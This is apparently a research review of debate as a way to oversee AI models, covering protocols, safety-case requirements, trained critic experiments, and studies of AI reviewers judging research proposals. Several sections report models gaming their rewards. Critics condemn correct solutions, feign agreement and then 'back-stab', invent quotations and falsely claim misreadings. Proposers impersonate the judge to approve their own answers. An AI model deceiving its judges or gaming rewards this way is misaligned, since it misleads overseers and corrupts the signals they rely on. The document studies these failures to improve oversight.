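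An unstated assumption is worse, because the critic assigns probabilities only to the subclaims that the proposer lists. Suppose the plan doesn't mention the grader, and the critic correctly believes that the grader will ruin the experiment. If the critic accepts every listed subclaim but gives the plan a low probability, the rules penalise it for inconsistency, even though its judgement of the plan is correct.

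A plan with ten necessary assumptions has a ρ of 10, even if all ten are true. A dishonest critic could claim that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This puts the plan's chance of success at zero but gives each assumption a 90% chance of being true. When the judge confirms the assumption that the proposer picked, the critic is off by only 10 percentage points, although its estimate for the plan was completely wrong. The rules compensate for this by multiplying the stakes by ρ in each round.

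With that solution, training on debates of *d* rounds takes on the order of *ρ*ᵈ debates before the rewards carry a usable signal. For three rounds, this is 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and 1,000 when *ρ* is 10, by which point the researchers might as well check every branch of the argument. Arguing that the plan will fail is much easier, because one false assumption is enough and *ρ* is then 1. This difference is a precise form of the critic's advantage in attacking long arguments.

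Proposers can lower ρ by adding evidence. If the plan used two different graders and a panel of people, and any two of the three were enough to support the conclusion, ρ would be 1.5. If each had a 10% chance of error, the chance of a wrong conclusion would be at most 15%, however the errors were correlated.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol for other researchers. Barnes objected that it excluded honest arguments in which every step has to be right, such as proofs. She thought the protocol should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, and Irving agreed. The definition of stability at the time contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed. The corrected version, from July 2026, allows arguments in which every step has to be right in principle, but saves little or no work on them. The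 protocol rejects correct work if the proposer has only arguments that are too fragile for the chosen ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore accept the second row of the table for fragile arguments.

### Checking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then either show that the argument is too fragile, which makes the proposer lose at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim.

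Their measure of fragility, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to stability. To calculate it, the critic gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity *ρ* is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. The critic then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/*ρ*.

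| Argument | Sensitivity | Chance of picking an error if the conclusion is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stated assumption decides | 1 | 100% |
| Three measures agree, and any two are enough | 1.5 | At least 67% |
| 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority decides | About 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Ten assumptions, all necessary | 10 | At least 10% |
| 50 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority decides | 50 | At least 2% |

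If all three rounds have the same structure, the chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1 in 59 for the third argument and 1 in 1,000 for the fourth. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 175 debates for the third argument and 3,000 for the fourth. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions.

The critic cannot invent a flaw, because its only attack is a calculation of fragility that anyone can check. An honest proposer with a sturdy argument always wins. Honest play is also each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does, which is a much stronger guarantee than the one for prover-estimator debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes removing the critic and having a single prover convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, that method also needs either an argument that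 survives a few wrong answers or human judgements with a special mathematical structure.

Li and colleagues defend the limit on sensitivity by pointing out that human judgement is fuzzy, so people should distrust an argument that a few small errors could overturn. But the judge in their proofs gives a fixed yes or no to every question, and that answer counts as the truth. If a real judge wrongly ruled against 1% of true statements at random, a sound claim would lose at least one of 175 debates about 83% of the time. Someone could count the losses instead of rejecting a claim after the first one, but telling sound claims from flawed ones would then take more debates.

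The proofs also assume that the listed subclaims are enough to settle the claim, and that the judge can easily verify this. In open-ended work, the two sides often disagree about whether the subclaims are enough. Li and colleagues' motivating example is a social-science project with an unstated requirement that the researcher not calculate hundreds of statistics and then report the most surprising one. If the proposer leaves this requirement out of the subclaims, every listed subclaim could be true and a random check would find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano's earlier rules allowed a debater to dispute whether a set of true statements supported the conclusion. A similar rule would let a critic raise the missing requirement, but the judge would still have to decide whether it mattered.

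### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate to answer multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. They mostly used a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but also tried versions with three and eight billion. Larger commercial models acted as the judge.

Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the published sample debate it gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The proposer's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Its average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and it hardly behaved differently from the original model. The judge's rulings were noisy, so the rewards only weakly reflected who was right.

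Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in training, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. The first point is fair, but the evidence for the second is weak. The proposer barely changed, so the experiment didn't really test the incentives. The debates were also short, none of them contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the models were tiny compared with those that researchers want to supervise this way. Much larger models have since learned a good deal from simpler forms of debate training. Still, the theory assumes that models can break a claim into relevant subclaims, and the experiment shows that they may lack this skill.

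### What a safety case would still need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
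- An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- That share stays small after release, because training continues.
- The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim requires evidence that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, such as raising a strong objection that a critic would prefer people not to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get that evidence. The second claim requires a protocol that still works when flaws are hidden, stable arguments for most of the relevant questions, and judges without large systematic errors. Random errors should average out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that all judges share.

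In prover-estimator debate the judge sees only the last step, so a bad argument could still succeed if the proposer gave a word one meaning in one subclaim and a different meaning elsewhere. Cross-examination was meant to prevent this, but nobody has yet combined it with prover-estimator debate.

Buhl and colleagues limit the sketch to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude those that involve value judgements. This makes the argument easier to defend but leaves out part of what a judge of open-ended work does. Whether a plan's test questions are varied enough depends partly on a value judgement about how bad it would be to approve a misleading experiment.

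They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet, and experiments have tested only parts of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for example, examines whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers to tasks that a program can check.

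## What critics learn when they are trained to win

In 2026, two research teams trained language models to debate competition mathematics, usually in front of a weaker judge. In both experiments the critics learned to attack correct solutions, but the proposers still got better at solving problems. The researchers kept the known answers out of the debaters' rewards because nobody would have such answers for open-ended work.

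### Critics that agreed first and attacked later

The smaller experiment used the model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, on the harder problems from a standard collection. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the debaters' model. In the short version of the debate, the critic responded once to the solution and the judge then decided. The long version added a rebuttal by the proposer and then a final statement by the critic.

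With the weaker judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. Both versions of debate led to higher accuracy than training the proposer to persuade the judge without a critic, but lower accuracy than training it on the known answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly.

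The verdicts, however, got worse. In long debates before the weaker judge, the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected rose steeply after about 50 training steps. It rose more slowly with the stronger judge. The critics had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language. In long debates they also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then call it incorrect in the final statement. The researchers called this a back-stab. It gives the proposer nothing to rebut until it is too late to respond.

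These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to reason more briefly rather than from getting better at mathematics.

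### Debate at a larger scale

Kenton and colleagues ran the other experiment at Google DeepMind on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

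| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training went on. This stability may matter more than the gain for open-ended work, because nobody can measure accuracy there to decide when to stop training.

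The figure for debate pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the figure without a critic pools three, and the last comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The proposers trained without a critic learned to insert passages in which they impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic and approved their own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of their solutions contained such passages. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left in a pile after lunch. The proposer answered 128, wrote that the critic "can't find flaws", and called the result an "easy win", and the judge accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because the last letter could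 arrive at various points in the afternoon or might already have been typed.

Proposers that faced a real critic did not develop these tricks, though they still took shortcuts. Their critics settled on two approaches. The first was to point out steps the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. In one debate, the proposer's answer depended on a boundary value at which an equation had one real root instead of the required three. The critic explained this in under 100 words and won.

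The critics also nitpicked the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes changed one or two of the judge's eight verdicts, but rarely a majority. The critics often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end.

### An honest prompt and a dishonest reward

Most of these critics had instructions to be honest. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm correct solutions, ignore minor issues, and never mislead the judge. A second prompt instructed the critic to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. After training, Kenton and colleagues found the same adversarial nitpicking under both prompts.

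The result makes sense because a prompt influences what the critic tries first, but the reward determines what it keeps doing, and the reward was the same under both prompts.

The instructions did affect the critics' vocabulary. Asking a critic to raise only material objections can evidently teach it to describe any objection as material. Both prompts asked for the "single, outcome-changing error" in a wrong solution. In one debate, the proposer had correctly found both solutions to a problem about a geometric sequence, checking separately what happens when the first term is zero. The critic claimed that this separate check was contradictory and called it a "single, outcome-changing error". The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

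When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it could seldom solve the problems itself, the critics behaved worse. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. They added bold type and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Their valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes, which such a judge can confirm without doing any mathematics.

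A critic trained to win learns to raise the flaws that its judge can recognise. In open-ended work, these may not be the flaws that matter most.

### Why the critics attacked correct solutions

One cause is that neither experiment rewarded honest concession. One way to reward it is to allow draws, but in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic. The researchers give few details, so other ways may still work.

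The order of speaking also helped the critics. They saw the whole solution before choosing their attack, and in most versions they spoke last. The back-stab would fail if the proposer could answer the critic's final statement. If both sides wrote their final statements at the same time, the critic would lose the advantage of going last but would still see the solution before attacking it.

With the weakened judge, giving the proposer the last word raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge. The proposers also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct in their rebuttals, but the judge gave more weight to the mathematics.

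The judge's biases were another cause. The standard judge favoured long critiques, so critics without a word limit wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They saw critics demand a particular verdict, citing a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Critics behave this way only partly because they don't know which solutions are correct. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to say whether solutions were correct and rewarded it according to the known answers. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could tell many correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict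 too rarely. Training critics to argue for the truth would not be enough if the judge's decisions don't reward them for explaining it well.

### Is a dishonest critic acceptable?

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer improves. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they instructed both sides to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems correctly, apparently because this was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge often believed it. Even so, the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates with that judge. The Qwen experiment also supports their position, since accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A proposer can still learn if false objections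 lower its reward for good and bad work alike.

But the collapse without word limits shows that a dishonest critic can also ruin the training. The critics had the same incentive in both cases and differed mainly in how much they could write. So the defence holds only while correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones, and this is hard to check on open-ended tasks.

The comparison with a lawyer is also too generous. A lawyer may argue for a guilty client but may not fabricate evidence, and inventing a quotation is closer to fabrication than to advocacy. Debate training could enforce a similar distinction with a simple program that searches the proposal for every passage the critic puts in quotation marks and discards the objection if the passage isn't there. Kenton and colleagues don't report trying this. The check would work as well for a research proposal as for a proof, though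 critics could still misrepresent the work in their own words.

A more serious problem is that the proposer and the critic are the same model, so it keeps what it learned by writing the critic's text even if that text is thrown away after training. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might learn to cheat more generally. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic might become less honest as a proposer. Their experiments measured whether its final answers were correct, which would not reveal such a change. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

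### What word limits achieve

The word limit is the remedy with the clearest evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that training failed without a limit and succeeded with every limit they tried. Peak accuracy was similar across the limits, but critics with the longest one, 150 words, became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

The limit prevents a critic from winning through length alone, but it doesn't prevent short, false objections. The complaint about the geometric sequence fitted easily within the limit. The limit also restricts good critics, and Kenton and colleagues worry that a critic with a subtle point may not have room to explain it.

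A tight length limit probably does more harm when critics review research proposals than when they review mathematical solutions. Many errors in a mathematical solution lie in one line, and a critic can quote the line and say what is wrong with it. To explain that a study's grader may be scoring responses as firm because of their formatting, a critic has to describe the bias, give evidence that such graders have it, and say how it would distort this particular result. The objection "There is no control group" takes only five words. A tight limit therefore favours short objections, and false objections are often shorter because they come without evidence.

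Researchers could instead limit the number of objections and allow more room to support each one. This would discourage a critic from listing every conceivable complaint. But a judge biased toward length might still prefer the longer critique, so researchers would have to test the change before relying on it.

### Critics that know more than the judge

A critic helps only if it can tell the judge something the judge would otherwise miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when this happens, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critics were not trained to win and could choose whether to agree with the proposer. The paper compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed.

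The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself instead of just summarising the debate.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
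| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate, where it seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking.

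Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the study can't show which of them matters more. Nor does it show that the successful judges could resist a misleading critic. Their accuracy was within three points of the critic's own, which suggests they adopted most of its mistakes along with its insights. This did little harm because the critics' mistakes were mostly missed errors, but a critic trained to win reports errors that don't exist.

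The study recommends measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge before using debate to assign rewards. That is sensible, but researchers would have to repeat the test during training, on a sample of work whose quality they already know. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also conceded often at first, so an early test would have made them look much more trustworthy than they later became.

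### Does the critic need training at all?

If training makes critics dishonest, one option is to leave them untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this by selecting among many arguments instead of training a model. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted whichever of several solutions the judge considered best, and the critic submitted whichever of several critiques the judge considered most damaging.

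Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques was much more useful than picking the harshest one, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Averaging makes the reward depend less on one lucky or misleading objection, and a developer could also use it for research proposals.

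The examples show why a more damaging critique isn't always better. In one programming problem, a random walker on a network had to visit every point, and the proposer had guessed a formula for the expected number of steps. In an ordinary critique, the critic tried several small cases and decided that the formula kept "accidentally" giving the right answer, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. In the most damaging critique, the critic found a case in which the formula gave 6 and declared that the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

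Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The formula is wrong there, but so is the critic's value. The network is a line of three points, and the walker starts in the middle. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the correct value is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false calculation, which would have been just as persuasive against a formula that correctly gave 5.

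In another problem, even the strongest critique did not identify an input on which a faulty program failed. It included a "concrete failing case", but its own walkthrough of that case concluded that the program gave the right result. It then raised the possibility that a longer case might fail. The critique was correct that the program had a fault, but selecting harsher critiques made accuracy worse on this problem.

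Selection is a limited substitute for training because it can only choose among arguments that the model already produces. It can't reveal a trick that a critic would learn on one problem and reuse on all the others. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, debates with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. A fixed critic might also work well at first and then fail as the proposer learns its habits, and a test without training wouldn't show that failure.

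### Rewarding only confirmed flaws

Another approach is to have an outside checker, rather than the judge, decide whether the critic is right. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write short biographies and computer programs. The critic named one specific point on which the work probably failed, such as a false date or an input that would break the program. The checker then compared the claim with Wikipedia or ran the program. If it confirmed the flaw, the critic received 1 and the proposer 0; otherwise the scores were reversed.

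This training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an eight-billion-parameter model. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed more than five times as many checks.

The reward is as one-sided as in the debate experiments, and the critic gains nothing by admitting that the work is correct. The critic also kept making false accusations, and late in training about 60% of the facts it called suspicious were true. But these accusations neither earned the critic a reward nor reduced the proposer's. The improvement came from protecting the proposer's reward and did not require an honest critic.

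To test how much depended on the checker, Wu and colleagues replaced its findings with random ones, and accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. They also tried a critic that did not learn. By the end of training, about 81% of its accusations were false, because the proposer had learned to avoid the errors the critic usually looked for. This result supports training the critic, although the selection experiment might suggest otherwise.

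In a test with a smaller model, biographies written against the fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than those written against the trained critic, 82.5% compared with 81.7%. But they contained about 18 correct facts each, while the others contained about 22. A score based only on errors would have favoured the less informative biographies.

A checker is hard to find for open-ended work. In a biography, a checker can look up each statement but can't object to important omissions. Many of the best objections to a research proposal are about what is missing.

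### Rewarding critics for finding everything

Where no checker exists, researchers can compare a critic's objections with those of human experts, but the choice of score then matters a great deal. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Existing models often chose correctly for poor reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique did not match the human one about 26% of the time. For one smaller model, the figure was 44%. Some of these critiques may have been sound but different from what the human wrote.

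To reward better critiques, the researchers considered measuring recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. In a test on 49 examples, recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad ones. But they decided against it because rewarding recall tended to cause reward hacking. An extra criticism can raise recall but never lower it, so the safest policy is to list everything that could possibly be wrong.

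They used a score called F1 instead, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert finds two important flaws in a proposal. A critic that raises 20 objections, including both flaws, has perfect recall but a precision of only 10%, and its F1 is about 0.18. A critic that raises one of the two and nothing else has an F1 of about 0.67. Wang and colleagues also removed minor points before comparing the critiques, so that a model could not gain by matching the human's nitpicks. Models trained this way chose the better answer more often than models rewarded only for their choices.

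Recall was the best measure of critiques until critics were trained to maximise it, so a score can pass a careful test and still fail as a reward. F1 is harder to exploit, but when it is applied to research, it counts a fatal flaw that the expert overlooked as the critic's error. Critics trained on F1 would learn to repeat what reviewers usually say, which is a poor way to find unstated assumptions that a whole field shares.

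### Penalising spurious critiques

A more direct remedy would be to penalize the critic whenever someone shows that its objection is spurious. Neither of the two training experiments tried this. Whether it would work depends on the size of the penalty and on who decides which objections are spurious.

Suppose a correct objection earns the critic 1, conceding earns 0, and a false objection earns 0.25 on average because it changes two of the eight verdicts. The critic should then always object. Now suppose a checker catches half of all false objections, and the critic receives a penalty for each one caught. With a penalty of 1, a false objection loses 0.25 on average, so the critic should object if it estimates more than a 20% chance of being right. With a penalty of 5, a false objection loses 2.25 on average, and the critic should concede unless it estimates at least a 69% chance.

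The larger penalty would eliminate most bluffs, but it would also deter a critic from reporting a fatal flaw it thought 50% likely, which a sensible judge would want to know about. The penalty should probably depend on what the critic claims. A critic that claims a fatal error should risk a much larger penalty than one that raises a possible problem and suggests a test. Invented quotations could carry a heavy penalty, because the critic can always avoid them by copying accurately.

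It is harder to choose who decides which objections are spurious. The proposer gains when the critic loses, so it would call every objection spurious. The judge has no such incentive, but it would miss the spurious objections it believes, which do the most damage, and would fine true objections it failed to understand. A stronger model or a human expert could inspect a random sample of debates. This would be affordable if the fines were large enough to make up for the small chance of an inspection, but large fines would also make the critic less likely to raise objections and cause each of the inspector's mistakes to do more harm.

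### From known answers to research proposals

The successful experiments all relied on checkable answers, either to assign rewards or to test whether training had worked. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments where no such answer exists. Complaints about ambiguous wording, for example, seldom won a majority of verdicts in mathematics, where most problems have one natural reading, but they could be much more effective against a research proposal, which uses many terms that reasonable people define differently.

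An outside checker could settle some objections to the plan for reducing sycophancy, but using one in training could be expensive. Anyone can refute the claim that the plan has no control group by reading the plan. A checker could settle the style objection by removing the formatting and regrading the answers, and the single-run objection by training more copies of the model. But Wu and colleagues used about 77,000 checks to train one model to write biographies. If each check required fine-tuning a language model for $10, the total would be $770,000, and a realistic experiment could cost far more.

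No practical check would settle whether the method works on much larger models. A critic rewarded only for confirmed flaws would learn not to object that the method might fail on them, even when the plan promised results for larger models and the objection was decisive. It would be more honest than the critics that invented quotations, but it would concentrate on flaws that are easy to confirm.

Researchers would also need a way to tell whether the proposals were improving. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a weak judge and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That could expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not a bias that both models share, such as a preference for formatted text.

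## How well experts and AI reviewers criticise real research

When a proposal has no known answer, the judgments of experienced researchers can also serve as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers which of several research proposals they preferred, then tested how well AI models predicted their choices. This standard is imperfect, because the researchers at first agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

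### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. They started from 93 projects that human researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had the model infer questions that could have motivated those projects, added some of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection left three. Each proposal was about 280 words long, too short to state most of its assumptions.

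Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about six minutes per proposal working alone and four in discussion. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

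| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All together | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones after it. When all preferences are counted, agreement was slightly lower after discussion. Among confident researchers it rose by nine points, but the later figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. There is some sign that discussion helped, since averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%.

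For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept confident preferences given after the discussion, where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

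These figures come from unusually clear cases. For most pairs of proposals, a single expert's verdict would be a very noisy reward. Two of the ten researchers also supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts those two people.

### Which objections survived discussion

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Pointing to a sentence or a paper can usually settle these disagreements.

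Other disagreements are much harder to settle. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. So at least 44% of the disagreements came from objections that were unanswerable in a short conversation, or from different views about what is material. (Most of the rest fell into a miscellaneous group.)

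One pair discussed proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first researcher preferred a plan to check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple and necessary first step. The second preferred another plan and objected that this one wasn't novel. The first said she hadn't seen any papers on the subject, so part of the disagreement was factual. They agreed to disagree and kept their original rankings, though the objection had weakened the first researcher's preference and she now rated the two plans as equally good.

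The researchers had been instructed not to penalise a proposal for using the wrong model or dataset, since the team could fix that during the project, but to penalise one that repeated a widely read paper and added nothing. A debate judge could follow the same instructions, and critics would then gain less by complaining about details.

### Why AI judges disagreed with the researchers

Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested. It chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, but only 48% of the time when it reasoned as little as possible. The other models' scores, which went as low as about 41%, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance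 despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, since the researchers could talk to a colleague before giving their final scores and the models could not. But the models also made mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Their instructions were to ignore this, yet they based 42% of their explanations on it when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs.

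Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers about importance closely matched their own choices but barely predicted the researchers'. Their answers about novelty predicted the researchers' choices fairly well but had almost no connection with the models' own. The models could evidently recognise something the researchers cared about, but gave it little weight. A critic that pointed out a lack of novelty to such a judge might therefore give it no new information.

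Models that agree poorly with experts can still be good at research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models on eight machine-learning tasks with measurable results. The model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempt at each task, typically needing 2.3 times less computation to reach the lower of the two final scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

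Opus 5.5 is newer than the Claude models in the TASTE test, so progress between models may explain part of the contrast. The tasks are also very different. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment, the model could try something else when an idea scored badly, while a judge reading a proposal gets no such feedback. Some of the proposals the researchers disliked may also have worked if someone had carried them out.

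### Approving too much or too little

A judge in debate training may have to decide whether one plan is sound, instead of choosing between two. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. From 35,209 submissions, they kept those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and agreed about the soundness of the methods, and excluded papers with middling marks for soundness. Reviewers had given high marks to 641 of the remaining papers and low marks to 458. A model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results.

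Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. One was a standard request for a structured assessment. The other was a strict instruction to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified.

| Judge and prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 |
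| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The models approved far too much under the standard prompt and rejected far too much under the strict one. On average they were right about 64% of the time with the standard prompt and 54% with the strict one, compared with 58% for approving everything.

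The last column matters most for training. If approval earns the proposer 1 and rejection earns 0, the difference between the two approval rates is the proposer's average gain from submitting a sound plan instead of an unsound one. The strict prompt lowered the average reward for every kind of work but hardly changed this gain. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge, because rejecting everything gives the proposer no reason to improve. A level of strictness that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

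A lenient judge's rejections can still be informative. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 rejected 28.2% of the unsound proposals and only 2.8% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. About 88% of the proposals it rejected were unsound, compared with about 42% of all the proposals. Its approvals were much less informative, since about 35% of the proposals it approved were unsound.

The labels came from conference reviewers who had read whole papers, including results, and some of the flaws they found may not be visible in a plan. So Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and the disagreements in TASTE suggest that a second researcher might often have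 disagreed.

### When readers prefer the AI's review

Inside Higher Ed reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared whole reviews, pairing each of 134 human reviews of 124 scholarly papers with one they had Claude Opus write. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays people to comment on drafts. King says they had hoped to find a good case for human reviewing.

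GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, which would be 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor judged every pair. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas the judges assessed, including methods and weaknesses.

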